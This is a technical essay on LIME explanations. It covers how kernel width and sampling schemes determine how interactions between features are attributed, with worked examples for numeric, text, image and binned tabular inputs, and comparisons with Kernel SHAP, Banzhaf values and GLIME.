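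For two interacting inputs, the second difference gives a lower bound on d. For f = x₁·x₂, with each input ranging from 0 to 4, the second difference over the corners is 16. Any linear surrogate has a second difference of zero, so its absolute errors at the four corners must sum to at least 16, and at least one of them must be 4 or more. The best surrogate achieves exactly 4, so d is 4, or 16 as a squared error. The surrogate with slopes (3, 2) that is exact at (2, 3) does worse, because it predicts 6 at the corner (4, 0), where f is 0. The proof's second neighbourhood is the line from (2, 3) to that corner.

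The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood can reach far beyond any change that a user cares about, and the theorem concerns the worst error there, not the average error that LIME minimises. An explanation could therefore be nearly exact along most of the line. One explanation can also still be the best for a given neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile only if nobody has specified the neighbourhood.

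The same problem affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's life-expectancy predictions for 100 test points, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. When they replaced those features with zeros, LIME and other methods that compare the input with zeroed values did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. If a benchmark uses only one kind of change, which method does best therefore depends partly on that choice.

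### Experiments on the kernel width

In *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter from LMU Munich, Kopper varied the kernel width on models for which he knew the correct local answer. He turned off binning and strongly recommends doing so. In the simplest case, a random forest learned a wavy relationship between one input and the output. The correct slope around the chosen instance was about −4.5. LIME recovered this slope with a width of 0.08, but with a width of 2 its average slope was 0.64.

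He then simulated three correlated inputs, one of which had a slope of 5 below a threshold and no effect above it. LIME recovered the correct slope on either side of the threshold at kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Wider kernels pulled the estimate towards the overall average of 2.5, and at widths below 0.1 the estimate varied greatly over 100 repeated explanations. When an input's slope changed twice, from −4 to 3 and then to −3, a smaller range of widths worked. When the model was linear, any width worked unless it was very small.

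The simulated relationships are curved or kinked in single inputs, but they are all additive. They show how LIME handles curvature, but the range of good widths could be quite different for a model with interactions.

Kopper also explained a random forest's predictions of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. He repeatedly selected the three most important features at kernel widths from almost 0 to 20 and counted how often each appeared. For one day, temperature, wind speed and weather were consistently selected at widths between 0.5 and 1. For many other days, he found no width that was both local and stable. The selection was erratic for narrow kernels, and once it stabilised at wider ones, it consisted of features that matter across the whole dataset.

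Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, compared two widths on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 records and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the records and ran LIME on the rest, first with the median distance between records as the width, a common rule of thumb, and then with half that distance. Between the two widths, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. They call halving the width a slight change, which understates it. Some of the sign changes may also be sampling noise in coefficients near zero, since the comparison doesn't include repeated runs at the same width. Still, a user has no obvious reason to prefer one of these widths to the other.

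The same paper also tests LIME on a model with interactions, whose output is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. Averaged over 50 runs, only 53% of the inputs that LIME ranked highest were in use at the instance being explained. A global measure, which gives every instance the same ranking, scored 50%. On a second model, built from products that switch on and off, LIME scored 44%. Amoukou and Brunel's proposed method scored 97% on the first model and 67% on the second. It groups records for which the model relies on similar features, then measures how much the prediction error in each group rises without a given feature.

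They argue that a sound method should give no importance to inputs the model isn't using at the instance. Whether LIME does this depends on the neighbourhood. With independent inputs, the slope for x₃ is the weighted share of samples in which x₆ is positive. For an instance with x₆ = −0.5 and Gaussian samples centred there, the slope is 0.16 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and below 0.01 if it is 0.2. The larger value isn't an error if x₆ could plausibly cross zero, because then x₃ would matter. LIME ran with its default settings in these tests, so the low scores also reflect binning and a wide kernel.

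### Why narrow kernels are noisy

The usual objection to making the kernel as narrow as possible is that narrow kernels make explanations unstable, but the evidence on this seems to conflict. Kopper found instability at small widths, whereas in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, explanations stabilised with fewer samples when the neighbourhood was smaller. Their theory predicts the opposite for very small neighbourhoods, a mismatch they attribute to the theory's worst-case bounds.

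Separating the size of the neighbourhood from the way LIME samples it resolves much of the conflict. For x₁·x₂ with N Gaussian samples drawn directly from the neighbourhood, the typical error of the slope for x₁ is √3·s₂/√N. With 5,000 samples, this error is 0.012 when s₂ is 0.5 and 0.002 when s₂ is 0.1. Smaller neighbourhoods give more precise slopes here because a smooth function looks more linear close up. Agarwal and colleagues used smooth networks and sampled directly. A forest with a jump next to the instance doesn't become more linear, so the noise can grow as the neighbourhood shrinks.

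A further problem with LIME's usual scheme is that it draws samples from the whole data distribution and gives most of them almost no weight. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σπ)²/Σπ², the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. For an instance at the mean of the data, with σ = 1 and ν = 0.5, each input reduces it by 40%. With 5,000 samples, the effective size is 3,000 for one input, 1,800 for two and 30 for ten. It is even smaller for an instance far from the mean.

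With so few samples, R² is also misleading. A surrogate with ten slopes fitted to 30 equally weighted samples of pure noise has an expected R² of about one third. Han and colleagues point out that LIME implementations don't hold back samples for validation, so they can overfit without anyone noticing. Computing R² on newly drawn samples would reveal the overfitting.

Both Kopper and *LIME Pitfalls* recommend sampling near the instance being explained. This avoids wasting samples on distant points and removes the drift towards the mean of the data. It can still produce unrealistic combinations of inputs, although a smaller neighbourhood contains fewer extreme ones.

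When the kernel is narrow, LIME's ridge penalty pushes the slopes towards zero, because the weighted errors add up to very little and the penalty dominates. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) argues that LIME doesn't need the penalty, which is meant for noisy data.

For the instance (2, 3), with 5,000 samples around (0, 0) and LIME's default penalty of 1, both slopes come out near zero at a kernel width of ν = 0.1, because all the samples except the instance itself have a combined weight below 0.1. The slope for x₁ peaks at about 1.8, at a width of around 0.7, and falls on either side, so no width brings it close to 3. Turning off the penalty stops it from shrinking the slopes, but a narrow kernel still needs enough samples nearby.

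### Rules for choosing a width

*LIME Pitfalls* states that there is no automatic procedure for choosing the neighbourhood. Existing proposals all need the user to decide what counts as good enough. Kopper suggests the smallest width that gives stable coefficients, which makes sense when narrow kernels are noisy. But if f is smooth and the samples are centred on the instance, the slopes only get more stable as the width shrinks, so the rule favours ever smaller widths and the slopes approach the gradient of f at the instance.

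With OptiLIME, the user chooses a value of R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. Visani and colleagues base this on a trade-off they observed on a curve with one input, where R² fell as the kernel widened but repeated explanations agreed more often. The search runs LIME at a few dozen widths, which took about two minutes per explanation on a laptop.

They applied it to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features, trained on the health records of 14,407 people. With R² set near 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old. The coefficient for sex was also about twice as large for the older person, which they took to mean that sex has a stronger effect in older people.

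That would be an interaction between age and sex, but two explanations are weak evidence for it. The two people also differ in other features, any of which might interact with sex. The kernel widths differ too. The model is built from decision trees, so its predictions change in jumps, and if the sampler treats sex as a number, the slope fitted across a jump changes with the width. The age slopes at 49 and 65 could differ simply because age has a curved main effect.

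The rule can fail on the product examples when samples come from the whole data distribution. For the instance (2, 3), a target of 0.9 leads to a width of 0.90 and slopes of 1.67 and 1.11, only slightly more than half the gradient. For the instance (1, 1), R² drops to zero as the width increases and then rises again, so two widths, 0.39 and 2.39, meet a target of 0.85 exactly. The slopes are 0.61 at the first width and −1.55 at the second, so a search for the widest acceptable kernel would return slopes with the wrong sign. Centring the samples on the instance avoids both problems for this function.

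Stadler and colleagues used OptiLIME's rule to set widths for 11 points on its one-input test curve. The chosen widths ran from 0.01 to 0.29, so no fixed width would have suited every instance, even on a single smooth curve. They warn that repeated runs of LIME take a long time when the black box is slow, and they focus on reducing the number of queries rather than on choosing the width. Their method places samples where they are most informative for a linear fit, which for one input means two clusters at equal distances on either side of the instance. With 10 samples per explanation, its weighted error, averaged over 100 runs, was smaller than that of random sampling at 10 of the 11 points.

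Samples that are ideal for estimating slopes may be poor for showing that a linear model is wrong, which matters if the aim is to notice interactions. For example, if every sample changed just one input at a time, none could reveal a joint effect, whatever the width of the neighbourhood.

It is better to start from the changes the explanation should cover than from R² or stability. A bank that wants to tell an applicant how small changes in income and debt affect a credit score needs samples centred on that applicant, with a spread similar to those changes. A low R² is then useful because it shows that a linear surrogate fits the model poorly in that range. Narrowing the kernel until R² improves makes the explanation more accurate, but only for smaller changes, which may not be the ones the applicant can make.

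## Choosing the kernel for features that are switched on and off

A word or a superpixel is either present, as in the instance, or missing, so curvature plays no role and there are no units to choose. The neighbourhood depends only on how many features are missing from a typical sample. This number doesn't affect the attributions for an additive model, but when features interact, it determines how much of the joint effect each one receives.

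### From kernel width to keep probability

A simplified version of LIME switches each feature off independently with probability 1/2. If on is coded as 1 and off as 0, the squared Euclidean distance between a sample and the instance is the number of features that are off. With the kernel exp(−d²/(2ν²)), where d is the distance and ν is the kernel width, a sample with k features off therefore has weight exp(−k/(2ν²)).

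That weight is a product with one factor per feature: 1 if the feature is on and exp(−1/2ν²) if it is off. The coin tosses are independent, so the features stay independent after weighting and only their odds change. Each one is on with probability

q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/2ν²))

The keep probability q is close to 1/2 for a very wide kernel and rises as the kernel narrows, to 0.62 at a width of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.9997 at 0.25. It is never below 1/2. In a ten-word sentence, the average sample is missing about five words with a very wide kernel and about one word at a width of 0.5.

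### How much of an interaction each feature receives

Any function of two on/off features has the form

f = a₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₁₂z₁z₂

where a₀ is the output with both features off, a₁ and a₂ are the changes from switching on one feature alone, and a₁₂ is the second difference. With more features there is one such term for every subset S: a number a_S times the product of the features in S. To find a_S, switch on exactly the features in S and subtract the terms of all the smaller subsets.

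When the features are independent, the least-squares coefficient of an on/off feature is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. Terms that don't include feature j have the same average in both groups, so they cancel. A term that does include j is zero when j is off. When j is on, the term equals a_S if the other |S| − 1 features in S are also on, which happens with probability q^(|S|−1). The attribution is therefore

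β_j = Σ a_S q^(|S|−1), summed over all sets S that contain j

A main effect counts in full, because |S| = 1. Each member of an interacting pair receives q times the joint effect, and each member of an interacting triple receives q² times the joint effect. If f is additive, the attributions are the same at every width, so an attribution that changes with the width by more than sampling noise must include some interaction. An attribution that stays constant may also include interactions, because they can cancel. In z₁z₂ − z₁z₃, feature 1 is part of both interactions and gets q − q = 0 at every width.

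### AND, OR and exclusive OR

The formula gives the attributions for the three basic ways of combining two features. In each case, both features get the same attribution, and R² is in brackets.

| Function | Terms | Each attribution | q = 1/2 | q = 0.9 | q near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | z₁z₂ | q | 0.5 (0.67) | 0.9 (0.95) | 1 (near 1) |
| OR | z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ | 1 − q | 0.5 (0.67) | 0.1 (0.18) | 0 (near 0) |
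| Exclusive OR | z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ | 1 − 2q | 0 (0) | −0.8 (0.78) | −1 (near 1) |

At q = 1/2, AND and OR get the same attributions, as in the earlier fits with equal weights, and the two inputs of an exclusive OR look irrelevant. A narrow kernel separates the three functions, because β_j then approaches the effect of removing feature j alone from the instance. Removing one input takes the output of AND from 1 to 0, leaves that of OR at 1, and takes that of exclusive OR from 0 to 1.

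These values are correct for single removals, but they can still mislead. A reader who sees 1 and 1 for an AND may expect the output to fall by 2 when both features are removed, but it falls by 1. For an OR, the values are 0 and 0, so the reader may conclude that neither feature matters, even though removing both flips the prediction. The OR case arises whenever an instance contains two features that are each enough for the same prediction, such as "superb" and "excellent" in one review.

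R² doesn't help much in choosing the kernel width for on/off features. Narrowing the kernel usually improves the fit for smooth functions of numbers, but for OR it drives R² towards zero. The output of OR changes only when both features are missing, and although such samples become rare, they still account for all the variation in the output. For AND, R² approaches 1 even though the second difference is still 1.

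### How feature selection loses interacting features

LIME often shows fewer features than it samples, so it can leave out features that affect the output. Suppose a model applies an exclusive OR, flagging text that contains exactly one of an opening and a closing bracket, and the instance contains both. Deleting either bracket changes the output from 0 to 1, but with q = 1/2 both attributions are zero.

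The selection methods in the LIME documentation all depend on what a feature contributes to a linear fit. Neither bracket improves the fit, even after the other is included, so forward selection does not favor either. The Lasso sets both coefficients to zero, and selecting by highest weight ranks them last. In a finite sample the estimated coefficients are not exactly zero, so a bracket might still be selected by chance.

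If the same model also adds 0.1 for the word "draft", and the user asks for one feature, LIME will usually return "draft" with an attribution of 0.1. The R² is about 0.01, so a user who checks it will know that something is missing. But LIME no longer selects the brackets, so a later step that looks for interactions only among the selected features can't find the one involving the brackets.

With a narrow kernel, the explanation misses different features. The inputs of an OR each get a coefficient of 1 − q, which is small here, so any feature with a modest main effect can outrank them. For images, the documented display function highlights only the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients by default, so it would hide the inputs of an exclusive OR, which each get −0.8 at q = 0.9.

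### Shapley and Banzhaf weightings

Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works by regression, fits the same kind of linear surrogate to on/off features with a different set of weights. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat both weightings as cases of one regression problem. For a sample with s of d features on, the kernel SHAP weight is proportional to

(d − 1)/(C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

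where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces the surrogate to match f exactly at those two points. With four features, a sample has weight 0.25 if one or three features are on and 0.125 if two are on. A sample with a single feature left counts as much as a sample with a single feature missing, so this weighting doesn't favour samples close to the instance.

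The resulting coefficients are the Shapley values. They split each term equally among its members:

β_j = Σ a_S/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain j

With all features on in the instance, Kernel SHAP gives each input 1/2 for AND, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for OR and 1 − 2/2 = 0 for exclusive OR. Its values always add up to the difference between the output with everything on and the output with everything off, which LIME's attributions generally don't. For these three functions, though, they equal LIME's values at q = 1/2. Kernel SHAP divides an interaction among the inputs by a fixed rule and doesn't show that there was one.

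The difference between the weightings shows up with three or more features. If a model needs three features at once, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. LIME gives each a coefficient of 0.25 at q = 1/2, 0.81 at q = 0.9 and nearly 1 with a very narrow kernel.

LIME's attributions at a fixed q are known in game theory as weighted Banzhaf values, which measure each player's influence on the outcome of a game. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, assume that players join a coalition independently, each with a given probability, and find the weighted sum that best approximates the game. The coefficients of that sum are the weighted Banzhaf values, and each one equals the average change in the outcome when that player joins a random coalition. With features as players and q as the probability of joining, this is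 the β_j formula. At q = 1/2 it gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, an established measure of voting power.

Marichal and Mathonet also show that averaging these values over every q from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, because the average of q^(|S|−1) is 1/|S|. Kernel SHAP has no kernel width to set, but it still involves a choice of neighbourhood, because it averages over neighbourhoods that range from nearly all features missing to nearly all present.

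### Where text LIME departs from the model

For a document with d distinct words, LIME's default text sampler draws the number of words to delete from 1 to d, all equally likely, and then picks that many words at random, rather than deciding on each word independently (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so a review that contains both "not bad" and "not cheap" has a single on/off feature for "not", and the attribution mixes the word's effects in the two phrases.

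The kernel uses cosine distance, which for on/off features equals 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept. The default width is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because the software multiplies the distance by 100. At this width, a sample that has lost half its words has a weight of 0.50, so the default neighbourhood includes text with many words missing.

Mardaoui and Garreau solve the least-squares problem exactly for a model that outputs 1 if p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. They leave out feature selection and the ridge penalty, which hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. Let α_p be the average kernel weight over all samples, counting the weight as zero unless p given words all survive. Define

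c = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁

σ₁ = −α₁, σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂)/(α₁ − α₂), σ₂ = σ₃ + c/(α₁ − α₂)

Each of the p words then has the attribution

β_in = [(σ₁ + σ₂ + (p − 1)σ₃)α_p + (d − p)σ₃α_(p+1)]/c

and every other word in the document has

β_out = [(σ₁ + pσ₃)α_p + (σ₂ + (d − p − 1)σ₃)α_(p+1)]/c

For p = 1 these are 1 and 0, as they should be. In general, their difference simplifies to (α_p − α_(p+1))/(α₁ − α₂).

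Take the five-word sentence "The soup was not bad" and the earlier sentiment model for "not" and "bad". Written as a sum of terms, the model is

f = 0.5 − 0.1·(not) − 0.4·(bad) + 0.8·(not)(bad)

LIME's coefficients for a sum of models are the sums of its coefficients for each model, so the coefficient is −0.1 + 0.8β_in for "not" and −0.4 + 0.8β_in for "bad". At the default width, α₀ to α₃ are 0.401, 0.257, 0.157 and 0.086, which gives β_in = 0.65 and β_out = −0.04. With a very wide kernel, β_in is 0.45 and β_out is −0.05.

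| | "not" | "bad" | Each other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, very wide kernel | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Attribution, default width | 0.42 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Fall in output if only this word goes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

The attribution of "bad" changes sign with the kernel width, and neither sign is a mistake. The effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present, and the width determines how often "not" is missing. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar reversal in one experiment, where the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, close to the default.

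The table also shows small negative attributions for "the", "soup" and "was", which the model ignores. Tsai and colleagues prove that an ignored feature gets exactly zero if the weighting treats the features as independent. In text LIME they are not independent, because every word is more likely to be deleted when a large number of deletions is drawn. The presence of "soup" is then a weak sign that other words are present, so its coefficient corrects for part of the interaction that the regression can't express. This effect is roughly proportional to 1/d, so it matters mainly in short texts.

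In long texts, when two words matter only together, LIME gives each a coefficient of about 0.5 with a very wide kernel and about 0.63 at the default width. The simplified model with q = 0.63 is therefore a reasonable guide to the default settings, at least for pairs.

Mardaoui and Garreau conclude that LIME gives meaningful explanations of small decision trees, since words in the rule get large coefficients and other words get small ones. That is a fair test of whether LIME finds the right words, but not of whether a user can work out the rule. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applies LIME to a classifier that accepts a review if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". When all three words are present, LIME gives "not" and "bad" equal positive weights and "good" a higher one. For a long review at the default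 width, the closed form gives about 0.20 each for "not" and "bad" and 0.57 for "good". Three words that each raise the score independently could produce the same weights.

Lopardo and Garreau compare LIME with Anchors, a method that returns a short set of words sufficient to keep the prediction. Anchors returns only "good", which is sufficient, but does not show that "not bad" is also sufficient.

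Even a linear text model can contain interactions if its preprocessing creates them. Many classifiers use TF-IDF, which scores each word by how often it occurs in the document and how rare it is elsewhere, then rescales the scores to give the document length 1. Deleting a word raises the rescaled scores of the others, so each word's effect depends on which others remain. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, with a very wide kernel and many words of similar importance, LIME's attribution for a word is about 1.36 times the word's contribution to the model's sum, which is its coefficient multiplied by its score. The ranking of the words is still right, but the sizes are too large.

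### Image LIME: replacement colour and distance

For images, LIME switches each superpixel on or off with equal probability. The two choices that matter are what replaces a missing superpixel and how the kernel measures distance. By default, LIME fills a missing superpixel with its own average colour, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021). The kernel uses cosine distance with a width of 0.25, and *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) lists the same settings.

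With cosine distance, the default width of 0.25 is wide enough to give an image with half its superpixels missing a weight of 0.50. For 60 superpixels, the average number in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, the probability that a superpixel is kept is about 0.51 after weighting. By default, then, image LIME works almost exactly at the point where AND and OR get the same attributions and exclusive OR gets none.

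Garreau and Mardaoui tested this with a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright. They applied it to a handwritten digit, with black as the replacement colour. When the shape lay inside one superpixel, that superpixel got an attribution of 1. When p superpixels shared the shape, each got about 1/2^(p−1), which is q^(p−1) at q = 1/2. The attribution halves even if only a small part of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. A shape spread over eight superpixels would give each an attribution below 0.01, which sampling noise could easily hide.

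The replacement colour determines which interactions the samples can show. Suppose the shape covers two superpixels, and the average colour of one is bright enough for the detector. Filling that superpixel with its average then changes nothing, so it gets a coefficient of 0 and the other gets 1. The detector still needs both regions, but one of them is never missing from LIME's samples. A black replacement would make the interaction visible and give each superpixel about 0.5, but a superpixel that is already black wouldn't change when LIME removes it.

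Comparing LIME with another method suggests that real image classifiers combine superpixels jointly. Garreau and Mardaoui computed integrated gradients, which average the model's gradients along a straight line from the fully replaced image to the original, and added them up within each superpixel. If a model is additive across superpixels, LIME and integrated gradients give each superpixel the same number, even if its individual effect is nonlinear. They compared the two methods' top five superpixels using the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images, but only 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large network, on ordinary photographs. Random lists would score about 0.05.

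The drop is consistent with stronger interactions in the larger network, but some of it could come from noise, because LIME used only 1,000 samples per image and the gradient average used only 20 steps.

### What GLIME repairs

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *Glime*, report much worse behaviour from image LIME at the same nominal width of 0.25. Their experiments replace the package's default cosine distance with Euclidean distance, which they say the original LIME paper recommends for images. At this width, that change alone takes the neighbourhood from very wide to very narrow.

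Their kernel is exp(−k/σ²), where k is the number of missing superpixels, without the usual factor of 2 in the denominator. At σ = 0.25, a single missing superpixel therefore reduces a sample's weight to e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. With 20 superpixels, a typical sample is missing ten of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about 2 in 100,000 samples are missing one superpixel or none. Restoring the factor of 2 makes the weights larger, but they are still far too small to matter.

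As with narrow kernels for numeric inputs, the ridge penalty then dominates and pushes every coefficient close to zero. On 100 ImageNet photographs, with 2,048 samples each, LIME's R² was almost zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. The ranking of these tiny coefficients depends heavily on chance. In one example with 16,384 samples, explanations from two random seeds had a Jaccard index below 0.4. Across the 100 photographs, the index for the top 20 superpixels was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples.

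These results don't apply to the package's default distance. With cosine distance and 1,000 samples, the weights add up to roughly 500, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%. Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should report the perturbation distribution with the attributions. For image LIME, the kernel width alone doesn't identify that distribution.

Tan and colleagues also object that LIME's samples are far from the image being explained. On ImageNet, the typical distance was about 0.7 times the length of the image as a vector of pixel values, roughly what blacking out half of an evenly lit picture would produce. The kernel can give distant samples less weight, but it can't add nearby ones. The explanation also depends on what replaces the superpixels that are switched off. When Tan and colleagues compared six replacements (five plain colours and the superpixel's average),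 the Jaccard index for the single top superpixel stayed below 0.7, even with more than 2,000 samples.

GLIME-Binomial fixes this by building the weights into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and gives all samples equal weight, so none is wasted. With enough samples, it converges to the same attributions as LIME. In the experiments, it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

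However, the stability at σ = 0.25 is hard to interpret. The keep probability at that width is 0.9999999, so with 60 superpixels, only about one sample in 150,000 would be missing any. A few hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original image, and repeated runs could agree perfectly without containing any information about which superpixels matter. The paper's guarantee doesn't help at this width either, because the number of samples it requires grows with exp(4/σ²), which is about 10²⁷. The results at larger widths are better evidence for the method. At σ = 0.5, the keep probability is 0.98, so a sample is missing about one of the 60 superpixels on average.

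Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the image instead of removing superpixels. This keeps the samples close to the original and avoids choosing a replacement colour. It also means the explanation describes the effect of slightly varying a region's pixels rather than removing the region.

On a scale from 1 to 5, ten people rated explanations of correct predictions and ten rated explanations of wrong ones. GLIME scored 3.37 against LIME's 2.96 for correct predictions, and 3.42 against 2.33 for wrong ones. For correct predictions, the raters judged how well an explanation matched their own intuition, so their scores aren't evidence that it matches the model.

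None of these changes lets the surrogate express an interaction. GLIME-Binomial estimates the same β_j as LIME with less noise. At σ = 0.5, two superpixels that matter only together would get 0.98 each, with an R² of 0.99, just as if each had an effect of nearly 1 on its own. Two superpixels that can replace each other would get 0.02 each. More samples would make these estimates more precise without changing the values they converge to. GLIME-Gauss has the same limitation because its slopes are average gradients, which leave out the joint term for a product of two inputs.

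## Using LIME's default settings for tables

By default, LIME converts every number in a table to an on/off value before it fits the surrogate, so the results for words and superpixels carry over to numeric tables, with some complications. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derive the values that the coefficients approach under these settings as the number of samples grows. The results below ignore the ridge penalty and feature selection.

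### From numbers to "same bin" marks

For a table of numeric columns, the default procedure runs as follows.

1. Cut each column at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four bins.
2. For each sample, draw one of the four bins in every column, independently of the other columns.
3. Draw a value inside each chosen bin from a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the training values in that bin, truncated at the bin's edges. The black box receives these values.
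4. Set the mark for a column to 1 if the sample's bin is the instance's bin, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Weight the sample by exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of columns whose bins differ.
6. Fit the linear surrogate to the marks.

The analysis assumes that all bins are equally likely in step 2. The LIME source code draws bins in proportion to their frequency in the training data, but quartile bins have nearly equal frequencies unless a column has many repeated values. For categorical columns, the code also draws each category in proportion to its frequency, and it sets the mark to 1 if the category matches the instance's.

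Step 4 discards most of the information because it leaves the surrogate with only two levels per column, "same bin" and "any other bin". If the instance is in the top quarter for income, samples from the quarter just below and from the bottom quarter are coded the same way and get the same kernel weight.

LIME's coefficients for f are exactly the same as its coefficients for a simplified model, f̄, that takes only the marks as inputs and returns the average of f over all samples with those marks. The explanation therefore can't reflect anything that averages out inside a bin or across the three other bins.

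By default, LIME's explanation for a table row depends only on which quartile bin each of the row's values falls in. Suppose a model has one input, spread evenly over [−1, 1], and outputs 1 above 0.9 and 0 below. Inputs of 0.6 and 0.95 share the top bin, [0.5, 1], where the model's output averages about 0.2, so both get an attribution of about 0.2 even though the model outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Likewise, two loan applicants in the same quarter of every column would get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model accepted one and rejected the other.

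### The large-sample formula

Let p be the number of bins and define c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)exp(−1/(2ν²)), which is the average kernel weight per column. With d columns, the attribution of column j converges to

β_j = c^(−d) · {p²c²/(pc − 1) · E[π z_j f(x)] − pc/(pc − 1) · E[π f(x)]}

where π is the kernel weight and E is the average over samples before weighting. The formula is easier to read in terms of the keep probability q, the chance after weighting that a column is in the instance's bin:

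q = 1/(pc) = 1/(1 + (p − 1)exp(−1/(2ν²)))

The attribution for column j is then the weighted average of f when the column's value is in the instance's bin, minus the weighted average when it isn't. This is the rule for words too, and the earlier formula β_j = Σ a_S q^(|S|−1) still holds if the terms a_S come from f̄ instead of f.

The difference lies in the value of q. For words that LIME deletes with probability 1/2, q never falls below 1/2. With four bins it can fall to 1/4, because a random sample lands in the instance's bin only a quarter of the time. As the kernel widens, q approaches 1/p and the attribution approaches

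β_j = p/(p − 1) · (E[f | same bin] − E[f])

In this limit, a column's attribution depends only on that column's bin. People in the same age bin get the same attribution for age whatever their occupation, income or health, so each column has four possible attributions across the dataset.

### Which default width is right

LIME's code and documentation both set the default kernel width to ν = 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns, so ν² = 0.5625d. The two papers by Garreau and von Luxburg give different defaults. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* has √(0.75d), and the earlier paper has 0.75d. The code's kernel is the square root of exp(−D²/ν²), which equals exp(−D²/(2ν²)), so the factor of 2 matches the analysis.

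All three versions give a wide kernel. At the actual default, q is 0.45 for one column, 0.34 for two and 0.27 for ten. A table with ten or more columns is therefore close to the wide-kernel limit, where a column's attribution does not depend on the other columns.

### Additive models and unused inputs

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also shows that if f is a sum of functions of single columns, LIME's attribution for each column depends only on that column's function. If f does not depend on a column, that column's attribution is zero, even when the other columns interact. For a linear model, each column's attribution is proportional to its coefficient.

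As with words, the kernel width makes no difference to the attributions of an additive model, apart from sampling noise.

The attributions still aren't slopes. The function f(x) = x has a slope of 1 everywhere, but with x spread evenly over [−1, 1], the attribution is the mean of the instance's bin minus the mean of the other bins. An instance at 0.51 is in the top bin, whose mean is 0.75, and the other three bins average −0.25, so its attribution is 1. An instance at 0.49 is in the next bin down and has an attribution of 0.33.

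The number of bins can reduce an attribution to zero. For an instance at 0.1, the attribution is 1 with two bins, 0.33 with four and 0.11 with ten. With five bins it is zero, because the instance falls in the middle bin, whose mean equals the mean of the others. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* describes this cancellation for linear models in general.

If the data are skewed, four bins can also give a near-zero attribution to a column that has an effect. In an exponential distribution, often used for waiting times, the values between the median and the upper quartile have exactly the same mean as the whole distribution. If LIME's samples had the same bin means as the data, every row in that bin would get an attribution of zero for a column with a constant, nonzero effect. LIME's truncated Gaussians shift the means slightly, so a column with a positive slope would get an attribution slightly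 below zero.

With the default settings, LIME's weight for a bin compares being in that bin with being in one of the others, and here zero is the correct weight. But someone who reads the line "waiting time between 0.69 and 1.39: 0.00" will probably think that waiting time doesn't matter.

### A product of two inputs

Proposition 5 of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* covers functions that multiply one factor per column. For two inputs, f = x₁·x₂, it reduces to

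β₁ = (attribution that x₁ would get in an additive model) × (weighted mean of x₂)

This has the same form as the unbinned result, where the slope for x₁ is the mean of x₂ over the neighbourhood.

Suppose both inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1] and the instance is in the top bin for each. The bin means are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The additive attribution of x₁ is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1 at every width. The weighted mean of x₂ is 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25, so each attribution is also q − 0.25.

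| Kernel width | Keep probability q | Each attribution | Surrogate's prediction at the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| very narrow | near 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| ν = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ν² = 1.125 (actual default) | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| ν² = 1.5 (default according to the 2020 analysis) | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| very wide | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Across the instance's cell, f averages 0.75² = 0.56. At the default width, the surrogate predicts 0.13 for that cell and gives each input an attribution of 0.09, so a reader would conclude that neither input matters much. In the simplified model f̄, the averages are 0.56 with both marks on, −0.19 with only one on and 0.06 with neither. The second difference, which measures the interaction, is 1. This is larger than any of the four averages, but the attributions reflect almost none of it.

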